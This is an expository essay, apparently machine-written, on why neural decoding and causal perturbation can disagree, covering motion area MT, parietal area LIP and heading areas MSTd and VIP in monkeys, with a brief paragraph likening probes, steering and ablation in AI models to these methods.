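# When decoded brain signals and causal perturbation disagree, and what this means for monitoring AI models by their internal states

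## What decoding shows and what perturbation shows

Neural decoding and causal perturbation are the two main ways neuroscientists connect a brain area's activity with what an animal perceives or does. In decoding, researchers record from neurons and use a statistical model to predict a variable from the recording, such as the picture on a screen or the option the animal is about to choose. In perturbation, they change the activity by silencing, stimulating or destroying the area, and then measure behaviour.

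Decoding shows that a brain area carries information about a variable. Perturbation shows whether behaviour depends on that area, at least under the conditions of the experiment. The two findings agreed in the most influential early case, the perception of visual motion in monkeys. In later experiments on several brain areas, researchers could decode a decision from neural activity, but silencing the same area had little effect on the decision. This conflict also matters for AI, since one way to monitor a model is to decode its internal states.

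### Reading a variable from neural activity

The simplest decoding uses a single neuron. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and many neurons in visual cortex spike faster for one kind of stimulus than for others. In the macaque's middle temporal area (MT, or V5), more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990, *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*). Each of these neurons has a receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which a stimulus can drive it. Each also has a preferred direction, which makes it spike most, and a null direction, which is the opposite. Someone who knows these properties can count the neuron's spikes on a trial and guess which way the stimulus moved.

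Population decoding uses the pattern of activity across many neurons instead of the single count. *The neural decoding toolbox* describes a pattern classifier, an algorithm that predicts from such patterns which experimental condition was present on each trial. Researchers fit the classifier to a training set of patterns paired with their actual conditions, then score its predictions on a separate testing set. According to *Comparison of Classifiers for Decoding Sensory and Cognitive Information*, above-chance accuracy indicates that the population contains reliable information about the variable, whether or not its individual neurons do. Experimenters can estimate the chance level by shuffling the data so that patterns and conditions no longer match. In *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion*, classifiers used the firing rates of direction-sensitive neurons in 200-millisecond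 windows. Their accuracy exceeded that obtained with shuffled data throughout the stimulus and reached over 80%.

A high decoding score doesn't show whether the rest of the brain uses the information. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, give an example from depth vision, which relies partly on small differences between the images in the two eyes. When experimenters reverse the contrast of one eye's image, so that bright dots there correspond to dark dots in the other, the viewer sees no coherent depth. Neurons in visual cortex still respond consistently to the differences, so a classifier could find a signal in their activity.

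### Measuring choices

To connect neurons with decisions, experimenters need a task in which the animal sometimes errs. William Newsome's group trained macaques to hold their gaze on a central spot while a field of flickering dots appeared to one side. Some percentage of the dots, called the coherence, moved together in one direction, and the rest appeared at random positions. After one or two seconds the dots vanished and two lights came on. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of the lights, and earned a drop of liquid if it was right. The monkeys were nearly always right at high coherence and close to guessing at low coherence.

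A psychometric curve plots such choices against the strength of the stimulus. Let c be the coherence, positive for motion in one direction and negative for motion in the other. A common form of the curve gives the probability P of choosing the first direction as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c + b)))

The slope, set by k, measures sensitivity. With a steeper curve, the monkey needs less motion to tell the two directions apart. The bias, b, shifts the whole curve sideways. If b is 10, the monkey chooses as though an extra 10% of the dots were moving in the first direction. A perturbation can alter sensitivity or bias without altering the other. Damage to motion vision should lower sensitivity, while an artificial motion signal should create a bias. Experimenters can separate the two effects when they fit the data. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, for example,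 one pair of fitted curves could differ only in sideways offset, and another could differ in both offset and slope.

Some papers plot the percentage of correct answers instead, and on that graph a shift to the right means lower sensitivity, not bias. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) report such a shift after silencing sites in MT in monkeys judging motion, and sites in V4, another visual area, in monkeys judging form. They express sensitivity as 1 divided by the threshold, the stimulus strength at which the animal reaches a fixed score. Newsome's group set that score at 82% correct.

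Choice probability is the standard measure of how closely a single neuron's activity follows the animal's choice. Britten, Newsome and colleagues defined it for a fixed stimulus in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (1996). Near threshold, the same stimulus sometimes leads to one choice and sometimes to the other. The researchers sorted a neuron's spike counts for one stimulus into two groups, according to the choice that followed. Choice probability is the probability that a count drawn at random from the preferred-direction group is larger than one drawn from the null-direction group, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the neuron's activity predicts the choice perfectly. Below 0.5, the neuron tends to fire more before null-direction choices.

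A trained animal chooses correctly on most trials, so any signal that reveals the stimulus will also predict the choice. Unless experimenters hold the stimulus constant, a decoder that predicts choices may be detecting only the stimulus.

### Tools for changing neural activity

Perturbation methods differ mainly in how long their effects last and how well the experimenter can confine them. The comparison below draws on two reviews, *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022), which concerns hearing, and *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* (Wurtz, 2015). For microstimulation, it also draws on Cicmil and Krug.

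| Method | What it does to tissue | How long it lasts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical lesion | Removes neurons, and often cuts fibres that pass through the area | Permanently | Other areas change and may take over the function |
| Chemical lesion, for example with ibotenic acid | Kills neurons near the injection but leaves passing fibres and the layout of the tissue intact | Permanently; researchers usually test behaviour the next day | Some recovery may precede the first test |
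| Muscimol inactivation | Mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA and so stops neurons from spiking | Begins within minutes and lasts for hours | The drug diffuses, and acts too slowly to separate the phases of a trial |
| Optogenetic silencing | Light acts on proteins in genetically modified neurons, either inhibiting excitatory neurons directly or driving inhibitory ones | From milliseconds upwards | Light may not reach the whole area, especially in large brains |
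| Microstimulation | A small current makes neurons and axons near the electrode tip fire | For as long as the current runs | The pattern is artificial, and activity may spread along connections |

Muscimol can silence the neurons at a site completely. In the monkeys that Hou and colleagues studied, it reduced spiking rates to zero. The local field potential, an electrical signal that reflects the combined activity of many neurons and the input they receive, persisted, though its power in response to the visual stimuli fell by 76% on average. According to Wurtz, animals recover from such an injection within a day or so. Slonina and colleagues stress that, with every silencing method, making sure the whole area is silenced increases the risk of affecting its neighbours. Spread beyond the target makes the area seem more important than it is, while incomplete silencing can hide its importance,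 because part of an area is sometimes enough for the task.

Lesions are also hard to interpret because their effects change over time. Wurtz describes monkeys that lost part of the primary visual cortex and could not detect spots of light in the matching part of the visual field. Within a month or two they could detect the spots again, although the tissue had not grown back. Tests during the recovery measured a mixture of the original loss and compensation by other parts of the brain.

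Researchers also use decoding and perturbation to study AI models. A model processes its input as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers decode these by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from the activations. They perturb the model through steering or ablation. In steering, they add a direction to the activations to change what the model does, which roughly corresponds to stimulation. In ablation, they remove a unit, feature or direction, much as a lesion removes neurons.

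### Four possible outcomes

If researchers both decode and perturb, there are four possible combinations of results. Each invites a conclusion, and each has rival explanations.

| Can researchers decode the variable? | Does the perturbation change behaviour? | The conclusion it invites | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Behaviour uses the information in this area | The area merely keeps other areas running, or the perturbation spread |
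| Yes | No | The area holds a copy that behaviour does not use | Other areas carry the same information or took over; the silencing was incomplete |
| No | Yes | The area supports behaviour without carrying the variable | The recording or the classifier missed the signal, or the perturbation spread |
| No | No | The area plays no part | The area matters in a different or harder task |

Most of the disputes arise when decoding succeeds and silencing appears to do nothing. That null result applies only to the task tested, so it does not settle whether the decoded signal matters. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that a brain area that is dispensable under one set of conditions may still matter under others. Even a small change in the task can alter the result. Slonina and colleagues describe animals that had to tell rising from falling sweeps of tone. Loss of auditory cortex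 severely impaired the animals when the two sweeps covered exactly the same frequencies, but the impairment was mild when the frequencies overlapped only partly, because an animal could then succeed by listening for the first or last frequency and ignoring the direction.

Much of the argument also depends on whether a perturbation shows that an area is necessary for a behaviour or sufficient for it. An area is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient, in the sense experimenters usually intend, if activating it produces the behaviour while the rest of the brain works normally. An area can be sufficient without being necessary. Activating the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, can bring back a memory, according to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, even though researchers have argued in a number of studies that retrieval does not need it.

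It is not always clear whether a brain region is necessary for a function. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises the question of whether a damaged region still counts as necessary if symptoms last only until the surviving circuits adapt. In Wurtz's monkeys, damage to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, did not prevent them from detecting spots, and damage to primary visual cortex prevented it only temporarily. When both lesions covered the same part of the visual field, the monkeys stayed blind there for the 4 to 15 weeks of the experiments. Testing each structure separately would have suggested that neither was necessary in the long run, though detection evidently required at least one of them.

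Activity in many areas probably changes how well or how often an animal does something without being strictly necessary or sufficient for it. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* likewise allows that an established causal relation need be neither necessary nor sufficient. An area's role can also be instructive, meaning that it supplies the information that determines the choice, or permissive, meaning that other areas need its activity in order to work but take no information about the choice from it. Silencing alone cannot easily distinguish these two roles, because behaviour suffers in both cases.

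### Motion in area MT, where the methods agreed

The experiments on MT were influential because they ruled out these alternatives one by one. Newsome and colleagues first injected a small amount of ibotenic acid, which destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as much coherent motion to judge the direction. Thresholds in the other half of the visual field did not change, which is evidence against a general lapse of attention or motivation. The lesion also did not affect the monkey's ability to judge the orientation of a stationary pattern in the affected part of the visual field. The deficit disappeared within a week. Another monkey, whose MT was completely destroyed on one side, had a smaller but permanent deficit.

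This left the permissive reading open, as the group recognised, because MT might supply only a steady, nonspecific drive to another area that held the real motion signal. So they asked whether MT neurons carry enough information for the task. For each of 60 neurons, they calculated how well an observer would do by comparing the neuron's spike count with that of an otherwise identical hypothetical neuron that preferred the opposite direction. In 76% of cases, the neuron's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's threshold on the same trials. One neuron reached 82% correct at 4.4% coherence, while the monkey needed 6.1% coherence to do as well.

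A neuron's firing can carry good information about the stimulus without being related to the animal's choice. Choice probability measures that relation. Britten and colleagues analysed 299 MT neurons from four monkeys and found a mean choice probability of about 0.55. On average, a neuron fired about 7% more on trials in which the monkey chose its preferred direction. The effect was too small to be significant in most single neurons, but across the sample it was beyond reasonable doubt. It remained when every trial showed an identical pattern of dots, so chance variations in the display could not explain it. It also appeared at 0% coherence, where there was no correct answer for a more attentive monkey to find. It vanished when the experimenters moved the dots outside the neuron's receptive field.

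Britten and his co-workers leaned towards a causal reading, in which fluctuations in MT influence the monkey's choice. Their main evidence for the direction of influence was timing. The difference in firing emerged within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant, whereas a signal returning to MT from a completed decision should have built up gradually. The argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks because, as Hou and colleagues point out, feedback is not always slow. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* more cautiously treats a choice probability as only circumstantial evidence that a neuron might take part in the decision.

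Microstimulation supplied more direct evidence. The method suits MT because neurons with similar preferred directions lie together in columns, so a weak current can excite a group that signals similar directions. Salzman, Britten and Newsome placed electrodes where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres, and matched the position, axis and speed of the dots to the neurons at the tip. On a random half of the trials, they applied 10-microampere pulses at 200 per second while the dots were visible. Earlier work suggested that such a current directly excites neurons within about 85 micrometres of the tip. The monkeys earned rewards only for reporting the real motion, so they had no incentive to follow the current.

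Stimulation significantly shifted the psychometric curve at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 the shift was towards the preferred direction of the stimulated neurons. In Newsome and colleagues' two examples, the current had the same effect on choices as adding 7.7% and 20.1% coherent dots to the display. At two sites only 250 micrometres apart, where the preferred direction reversed, stimulation pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to do. Cicmil and Krug report that the bias disappeared when experimenters moved the electrode by about 100 micrometres. It also disappeared when they raised the current to 80 microamperes, which made the monkeys worse at the task instead.

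These results are strong evidence that the monkeys used the motion signals in MT, but they do not show that MT is strictly necessary or sufficient. Monkeys with lesions could still judge strong motion, and stimulation changed the probability of a choice without determining it. Newsome's group claimed only that MT is necessary for "optimal performance" on the task. Stimulation had no significant effect at about half of the sites, although the neurons there had clear preferred directions.

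The experimenters had also chosen conditions that favoured agreement between decoding and perturbation. They used a stimulus meant to drive MT neurons strongly while giving other mechanisms little to use, and adjusted it to each recording or stimulation site. They warned that most motion perception might not depend on MT. Results from other tasks support this caution. Cicmil and Krug discuss a study by Uka and DeAngelis in which stimulating depth-selective sites in MT biased coarse judgements of depth but not fine ones, even though some MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance on the fine task.

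Still, the motion experiments set a standard for convincingly linking neurons to a decision, and Newsome's group proposed to trace the signal onwards from MT to find where it becomes a decision. Parietal cortex lies along that route, and researchers still dispute the answers from recording and silencing neurons there.

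## Silencing and stimulating parietal cortex during motion decisions

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is part of the macaque's parietal cortex. Many of its neurons fire when a monkey plans a saccade (a rapid eye movement) to a particular part of the visual field, called the neuron's response field. Monkeys report their judgement in the motion task with a saccade, so researchers looked in LIP for the stage at which motion signals from MT become a choice. They found activity that followed the decision closely, and microstimulation of LIP shifted choices slightly. Then one group silenced LIP and detected no change in the monkeys' decisions. Later experiments did find an effect, but in the most direct follow-up it faded within a few hundred trials.

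### Activity that builds up with the evidence

Shadlen and Newsome (2001), in *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, recorded from 104 LIP neurons in two monkeys. They chose neurons that kept firing while the monkey waited to make a saccade. In the motion task, they placed one choice target inside each neuron's response field. The other target and the dots lay outside it, so the dots should have driven the neuron very little.

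About 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared, the average firing rate began to rise if the monkey was going to choose the target in the response field, and to fall if it was going to choose the other. The change was earlier and larger with stronger motion. By the time of the saccade, firing was at nearly the same level before every choice of a given target, regardless of motion strength. Firing also differed between the two choices at 0% coherence and on error trials, which means the activity followed the monkey's judgement and not just the stimulus.

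The neurons might have predicted the choice only because they were preparing the eye movement, which a monkey can plan as soon as it has decided. Shadlen and Newsome reasoned that activity that only prepared the saccade shouldn't depend on the strength of the motion. In 45 neurons, they accounted for six properties of the saccade, including its speed and accuracy, and still found that firing depended on motion strength. For motion towards the response field, it was 3.9 spikes per second higher at 51.2% coherence than at 0%. This is small compared with the difference between the two choices. With strong motion, one example neuron fired at 39 spikes per second for one choice and 14 for the other. They concluded that motor preparation could not be the whole explanation, and described the neurons only as plausible participants in the decision.

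The build-up resembles a mathematical account of decisions, the diffusion-to-bound model. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, used a version in which a running total V, the decision variable, starts at zero and changes at every time step:

V(t) = V(t−1) + e(t)

Here e(t) is the momentary evidence, a random sample from a normal distribution with mean kC and variance 1. C is the signed coherence, and k sets how much evidence a given coherence provides. The decision ends when V reaches an upper bound, +A, for one choice or a lower bound, −B, for the other, so the same process determines both the choice and the time it takes. When the motion is weaker, V drifts more slowly toward the correct bound and noise affects its path more, so decisions are slower and more often wrong.

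On this account, MT neurons supply e and LIP neurons represent V. The nearly constant firing rate before a saccade would correspond to the bound. But finding a correlate of a process in LIP does not establish which computation the neurons perform, as Huk and Meister (2012) stressed in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*.

### A small effect of stimulation

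Hanks and his co-workers tested whether LIP activity could influence the decision. They stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys with currents of 10 to 20 microamperes. On a random half of the trials, the current ran from motion onset until the monkey began its saccade. The monkeys could respond whenever they were ready, so the experimenters could measure response times as well as choices.

Stimulation made the monkeys choose the target in the response field slightly more often, equivalent to adding 2.1% coherent motion in one monkey and 1.0% in the other. It also sped up choices of that target and slowed choices of the other. On control trials with a single target and no judgement to make, the current never triggered a saccade and did not measurably change response times, which is good evidence against a purely motor effect.

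The bias was much smaller than the one produced by stimulating MT, even though an earlier MT experiment with the same task used a current of only 5 microamperes. When Hanks and colleagues compared sites with similar effects on response time, MT stimulation had shifted choices by an average of 11.1% coherence and LIP stimulation by 1.6%. This difference fits the model, in which extra activity in MT adds to e at every step, so its effect accumulates, while extra activity in LIP adds only a fixed amount to V, moving it closer to one bound.

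They also roughly predicted the size of the effect. In one monkey, LIP firing had climbed from 42 to 69 spikes per second during a decision, a rise of 27. If stimulation added 5 spikes per second, the amount they inferred for MT, it would move V about 18.5% of the way to the bound. Fitting the model to the monkey's choices and response times gave an estimate of 16.9%. They warned against reading much into the match, because some of the numbers came from other animals and stimulation may not affect the two areas equally. The current may also have activated other areas through their connections with LIP. The experiment therefore shows that activating LIP, or something connected to it, can bias a decision, but not that decisions normally depend on LIP.

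### Silencing LIP without a measurable effect

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both MT and LIP in two monkeys, then silenced each area with muscimol. The monkeys viewed a cluster of 19 small striped patches, some of which drifted together, and judged the net direction of motion over seven pulses of 150 milliseconds each.

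The choice signal was much stronger in LIP than in MT. With identical stimuli, the mean choice probability was 0.70 across 96 LIP neurons and 0.54 across 90 MT neurons. Part of this gap may be due to when the researchers counted spikes. In MT they counted throughout the motion, but in LIP, according to their methods section, they counted from 500 to 100 milliseconds before the saccade. Much of that window fell after the motion had stopped, when the monkey may already have chosen a target.

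Silencing had the opposite pattern. Six injections into MT reduced sensitivity by 68.5% on average, and performance recovered in the same session when the experimenters moved the stimulus out of the affected part of the visual field. Over 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not significant (p = 0.16), and bias did not change significantly either. The monkeys also weighted early and late pulses much as they had before.

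The injections had clearly worked. Electrodes about a millimetre away confirmed the silencing in every session, and Katz and colleagues estimated that it extended at least 2.5 millimetres from the injection. The silencing also affected a control task, in which two targets flashed and the monkey could look at either one for a reward. Choices of the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere fell by 8.9% on average, and saccades to that side became less accurate. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes similar reductions in other experiments. *Effect of reversible inactivation of macaque lateral intraparietal area on visual and memory saccades* (Li, Mazzoni and Andersen, 1999) reports consistent changes in saccades after much smaller injections, of only 1 to 2 microlitres of muscimol.

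Katz's group looked for compensation in several ways. They tracked accuracy and bias through each session with a 40-trial running average and saw no initial deficit followed by recovery. In 13 of the 21 sessions, they also monitored performance while the drug was still entering the brain, and saw no consistent shift in either measure. The effect of silencing did not change systematically over successive sessions in a way that would suggest learning. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represented, so that the intact hemisphere would be less able to help, but performance still did not clearly change.

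They concluded that the decision signals in LIP did not appear to be critical for computing the decision. The signals might be feedback from other areas or a product of extensive training. But they allowed that LIP might normally contribute alongside other areas that can compute the decision without it.

### Moving the stimulus and silencing more tissue

Katz's group had placed a choice target, rather than the motion, in the part of the visual field covered by the silenced neurons. This matched the earlier recordings, but they noted that the reverse arrangement was worth testing. Yang Zhou and David Freedman tested it in a 2019 study, which UChicago Medicine describes in *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions also plays crucial role*. Their monkeys looked at a green spot if dots moved up and to the left, and at a red spot if they moved the opposite way. Silencing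 LIP impaired these judgements until the drug wore off. The researchers later recorded from the same pool of neurons and found that its activity correlated strongly with the same kinds of decisions.

Freedman interprets the results to mean that LIP matters more for making sense of a visual stimulus than for choosing an action. Other experiments from his laboratory support a role for LIP beyond planning saccades. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions and sensory modalities* summarises work in which LIP activity reflected the category of a motion stimulus even when monkeys reported it with their arms.

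This result explains only part of the dispute. The accumulation model was based on LIP neurons whose response fields contained a choice target. Zhou and Freedman showed that monkeys use LIP when its neurons represent the stimulus. This could mean that LIP helps to interpret the motion, but it doesn't show that the neurons representing the targets accumulate evidence for a saccade.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, returned to the arrangement with a target in the silenced field. They first mapped the LIP neurons that stayed active while a monkey planned a saccade, and found them spread over 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back. They then tried to silence most of this region in one hemisphere. Two monkeys judged motion, with the dots always in the unaffected visual field, and two others judged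 which of two targets had appeared first. Three of the four received muscimol. In the fourth, they used a virus to give LIP neurons an inhibitory receptor and activated it with clozapine.

All four monkeys became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. The bias was clearest when the last 100 trials before silencing were compared with the first 100 afterwards, using the first session for each of the three muscimol monkeys and a high-dose session for the fourth monkey. In most sessions the bias then declined over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500. It also weakened from session to session in the muscimol monkeys. The fourth monkey showed no such trend, but its clozapine dose varied between sessions, which could have hidden one.

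The neurons remained silent while behaviour recovered. At the end of their sessions, two monkeys were offered a piece of fruit on each side of the mouth, and both still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side. So the silencing still affected them, even though they had compensated for it in the trained task. Jeurissen and colleagues could not tell where the compensation came from. Possible sources included the remaining parts of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere and frontal areas with similar activity.

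### Compensation within a single trial

An experiment in MT suggests that compensation can be much faster. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) gave MT neurons a light-sensitive protein and used a weak red laser to suppress small groups with similar preferred directions. They turned the laser on during a random half of the trials. The motion lasted from 95 to 925 milliseconds, and the monkeys could not know in advance how long it would last.

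When suppression was strong, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction less often. As in LIP, this bias faded during the session. In the ten longest sessions, the bias was equivalent to 3.5% coherence over the first 500 trials and a non-significant 0.7% after that. It faded even though the laser suppressed the neurons slightly more in the later trials.

The bias also depended on the length of the trial. Early in the sessions, it was equivalent to 4.7% coherence for shorter stimuli but only 0.6%, which was not significant, for stimuli longer than about 350 milliseconds. The laser had suppressed the early part of the response equally for both, so something must have removed the bias while the dots were still moving. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later stages of the decision process treated the suppressed activity as unreliable and relied on other neurons, in MT or elsewhere.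 The evidence that trial length changed the effect on choices was fairly weak (p = 0.04), but it was stronger for a measure of the monkeys' confidence.

The finding matters for LIP because every stimulus in the main experiment by Katz's group lasted 1,050 milliseconds, long enough for this kind of compensation. But silencing MT severely impaired judgements of the same stimulus, so a long stimulus was not enough by itself. The results probably differed because Fetsch's laser affected a small cluster and left other MT neurons to represent the motion, whereas muscimol silenced much of the tissue that represented that part of the visual field. Fast compensation probably requires an intact source of similar information. Decisions that involve LIP may have several, because neurons in the frontal eye field, the superior colliculus and other areas show similar activity.

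### Recordings since 2023

Newer recordings have strengthened the case that LIP activity tracks the accumulation of evidence. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded from LIP and the superior colliculus at the same time. Activity in the two areas looked similar when averaged over many trials. On single trials, however, LIP activity drifted irregularly, much like V in the diffusion model, while the colliculus produced sudden bursts. A brief pulse of extra motion affected LIP for several hundred milliseconds and the colliculus more briefly. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues cite *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (Steinemann and colleagues, 2024) as showing that LIP firing on individual trials represents the decision variable that determines the choice and response time.

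Stine and colleagues then silenced part of the colliculus in one hemisphere. The monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often, and took 0.18 seconds longer when they did. Simple saccades to that side slowed by only 0.05 seconds. Sensitivity increased, which makes sense if the monkeys needed more evidence before committing. LIP activity built up for longer and reached 26.4 spikes per second near the end of the decision, up from 20.6 before the silencing.

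These results support the idea that the colliculus ends a decision once activity in LIP has built up far enough. They are weaker evidence that LIP itself accumulates the evidence, because LIP activity would also rise for longer during longer decisions if another area accumulated the evidence and LIP received a copy.

Brunamonti and Paré (2023), in *Neuronal activity in posterior parietal cortex area LIP is not sufficient*, studied LIP's role in launching saccades. Monkeys were instructed to make a saccade and sometimes then had to cancel it. LIP activity beforehand was no different whether they made the saccade or cancelled it. This activity therefore cannot be enough to launch an eye movement, which fits the idea that commitment happens in another area. The result does not show whether the monkeys used LIP to decide where to look.

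### Whether compensation explains the null result

Jeurissen's group and Katz's group both silenced LIP in one hemisphere and used choice targets on opposite sides in their main experiments, but the experiments differed in several other ways.

| | Katz and colleagues | Jeurissen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | Two | Four, of which two judged motion |
| Muscimol per session | 7.4 microlitres on average, containing 40 to 80 micrograms | Usually 20 microlitres, containing 160 micrograms |
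| Main behavioural comparison | Whole sessions with and without the drug, usually a day apart | 100 trials before and after silencing, within a session |
| Performing the task during the injection | Yes, in 13 of 21 sessions | No; the monkeys watched cartoons |
| Effect on perceptual decisions | None detected | A bias that faded within and across sessions |

The most persuasive explanation for the difference is that the two groups silenced different amounts of tissue. Jeurissen's group estimated that they silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz's group, and suspected that the smaller injections had spared many of the relevant neurons. Katz and colleagues had found no relation between the amount of muscimol and its effect, but none of their doses came close to 160 micrograms. According to Jeurissen and colleagues, an earlier study that cooled a larger part of parietal cortex also produced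 strong biases, but the cooling affected areas around LIP too, so it cannot show that LIP was responsible.

In a single session, Jeurissen's group gave one monkey a smaller injection of 8 microlitres, close to the average that Katz's group used, and saw no effect on its behaviour. This was the monkey's fourth session, and its bias had already become much weaker, so the lack of effect could be due to either the smaller volume or compensation.

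Timing alone is a less convincing explanation. Katz's sessions had a median length of 409 trials, so a bias like the one in Jeurissen's early sessions should have been visible in the running averages. Compensation could explain its absence only if the smaller injections caused a weaker bias or allowed a faster recovery. Katz's monkeys may also have adjusted gradually while performing the task during the injection, before the silencing was complete. That would fit their stable performance, but neither group tested this.

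Differences between the tasks are harder to assess. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous moving patches in the Katz experiment may have discouraged the monkeys from combining evidence over time, in which case LIP might have contributed little. But Katz and colleagues had chosen a narrow range of motion strengths to encourage the monkeys to combine evidence. They also saw no impairment with the traditional moving dots, although they ran only two such experiments. The stimulus's position cannot fully explain the conflicting results either, because Jeurissen's group found a bias with the dots on the unaffected side.

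Katz's result and the stimulation experiment might differ partly because Hanks's monkeys decided when to respond, while Katz's had to wait for a signal. *Time-adaptive modulation of evidence evaluation in rat posterior parietal cortex* also reports an effect of parietal silencing in rats that chose when to respond. But Jeurissen's monkeys had to wait for a signal too, so this difference cannot explain why they showed a bias and Katz's did not.

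Compensation is a reasonable explanation for some null results, but if recovery can happen before anyone measures behaviour, it could be used to explain almost any failure to find an effect. Reanalysing early trials is also risky, because researchers can try different definitions of "early" until an effect appears. *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions under risk* reports a brief effect of silencing parietal cortex that was found only after searching for a definition that made it significant, and it advises caution about the result.

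Researchers also disagree about what the bias means. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that silencing LIP on one side leaves the other side with evidence for and against both choices, so a bias is more likely than a large loss of sensitivity. That is a fair argument, but the same bias could arise if LIP only affected how much attention or value the monkey gave each target. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the bias to partial neglect of one side of space, and the effects they found on sensitivity were inconsistent between monkeys. Silencing LIP also biased choices in the same direction in Katz's free-choice task, which involved no motion evidence.

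The two groups disagree less about whether monkeys need LIP than their conclusions suggest. Katz's group allowed that other areas might make LIP unnecessary, and Jeurissen's monkeys eventually performed the task with much of LIP silent in one hemisphere. Neither experiment established whether LIP accumulates the evidence when the brain is intact. A stronger test would silence most of LIP in both hemispheres within milliseconds, on randomly chosen trials, and measure sensitivity from the first session. Without such a test, the 2022 result is good evidence that LIP can influence these choices, but not that LIP computes the decision.

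## Why a signal can predict a choice without causing it

The dispute over LIP was largely about how much tissue the silencing reached and how quickly the monkeys recovered. But even when silencing is complete and nothing compensates, a neuron can predict a choice without influencing it. One reason is that neurons share noise, so a neuron that doesn't affect the decision can vary along with one that does. Another is that a decision can change activity in sensory areas once it has started to form. Both explanations have figured in a long-running puzzle about heading, the direction in which one's body is moving. Of the two brain areas involved, monkeys can apparently do without the one that better predicts their choices.

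### Two areas that signal heading

In the heading experiments, a monkey sat on a motion platform facing a screen. On some trials the platform carried it forward and slightly to the left or right, which it sensed mainly through the vestibular organs of the inner ear. On others the platform stayed still and the screen showed optic flow, the pattern of visual motion that self-movement produces. The monkey then looked at one of two targets to report whether the heading was left or right. After training, monkeys could typically tell left from right when the heading was only a few degrees from straight ahead (Zhou and Gu, 2022, *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception*).

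Many neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) respond to both cues. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, compared 129 neurons from MSTd with 88 from VIP. The typical neuron discriminated headings about equally well in the two areas, but VIP neurons predicted the monkey's choices significantly better with either cue.

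Silencing the two areas gave the opposite ranking. In *Causal links between dorsal medial superior temporal area neurons and multisensory heading*, Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2012) injected muscimol at four sites in MSTd, two in each hemisphere, in 27 experiments on three monkeys. Thresholds for optic flow roughly tripled, while those for real motion rose by 11% immediately after the injections and by 19% twelve hours later. All thresholds had returned to normal by 36 hours, and saltwater injections did not raise them. A single injection in one hemisphere had no significant effect, so the amount of silenced tissue mattered here too.

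Chen, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for a Causal Contribution of Macaque Vestibular, But Not Intraparietal, Cortex*, silenced VIP. According to Cheng and Gu (2018), in *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, this made no significant difference to the monkeys' judgements with either cue, real motion or optic flow. Silencing the parietoinsular vestibular cortex, which responds to real motion but not to optic flow, greatly impaired judgements of real motion. The VIP recordings and the silencing of VIP came from different monkeys, so differences between the animals might have explained the mismatch. Lakshminarasimhan's group therefore injected muscimol in another monkey at VIP sites where neurons had predicted choices well, and got similar results.

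Stimulation also distinguished the areas, though less clearly. Gu's group stimulated 150 sites in MSTd. During optic flow, stimulation at 110 of the sites shifted choices towards the neurons' preferred heading, and 70 of those shifts were significant. During real motion, stimulation produced no consistent shift, even though muscimol had shown that MSTd contributes to those judgements too. Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to how neurons are arranged in MSTd. Neighbouring neurons tend to share a preferred visual heading, but their preferred headings for real motion are much less similar, so the current could not add a clear vestibular signal.

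Xuefei Yu and Yong Gu later stimulated sites in three areas while monkeys judged optic flow, and found significant effects in MT and the medial superior temporal area but not in VIP (Institute of Neuroscience, *New Insights into Decoding Mechanisms of Sensory Signals*, 2018). A poor match between the stimulating current and the layout of neurons could in principle hide an effect in VIP, but it would not explain why silencing VIP also had no effect.

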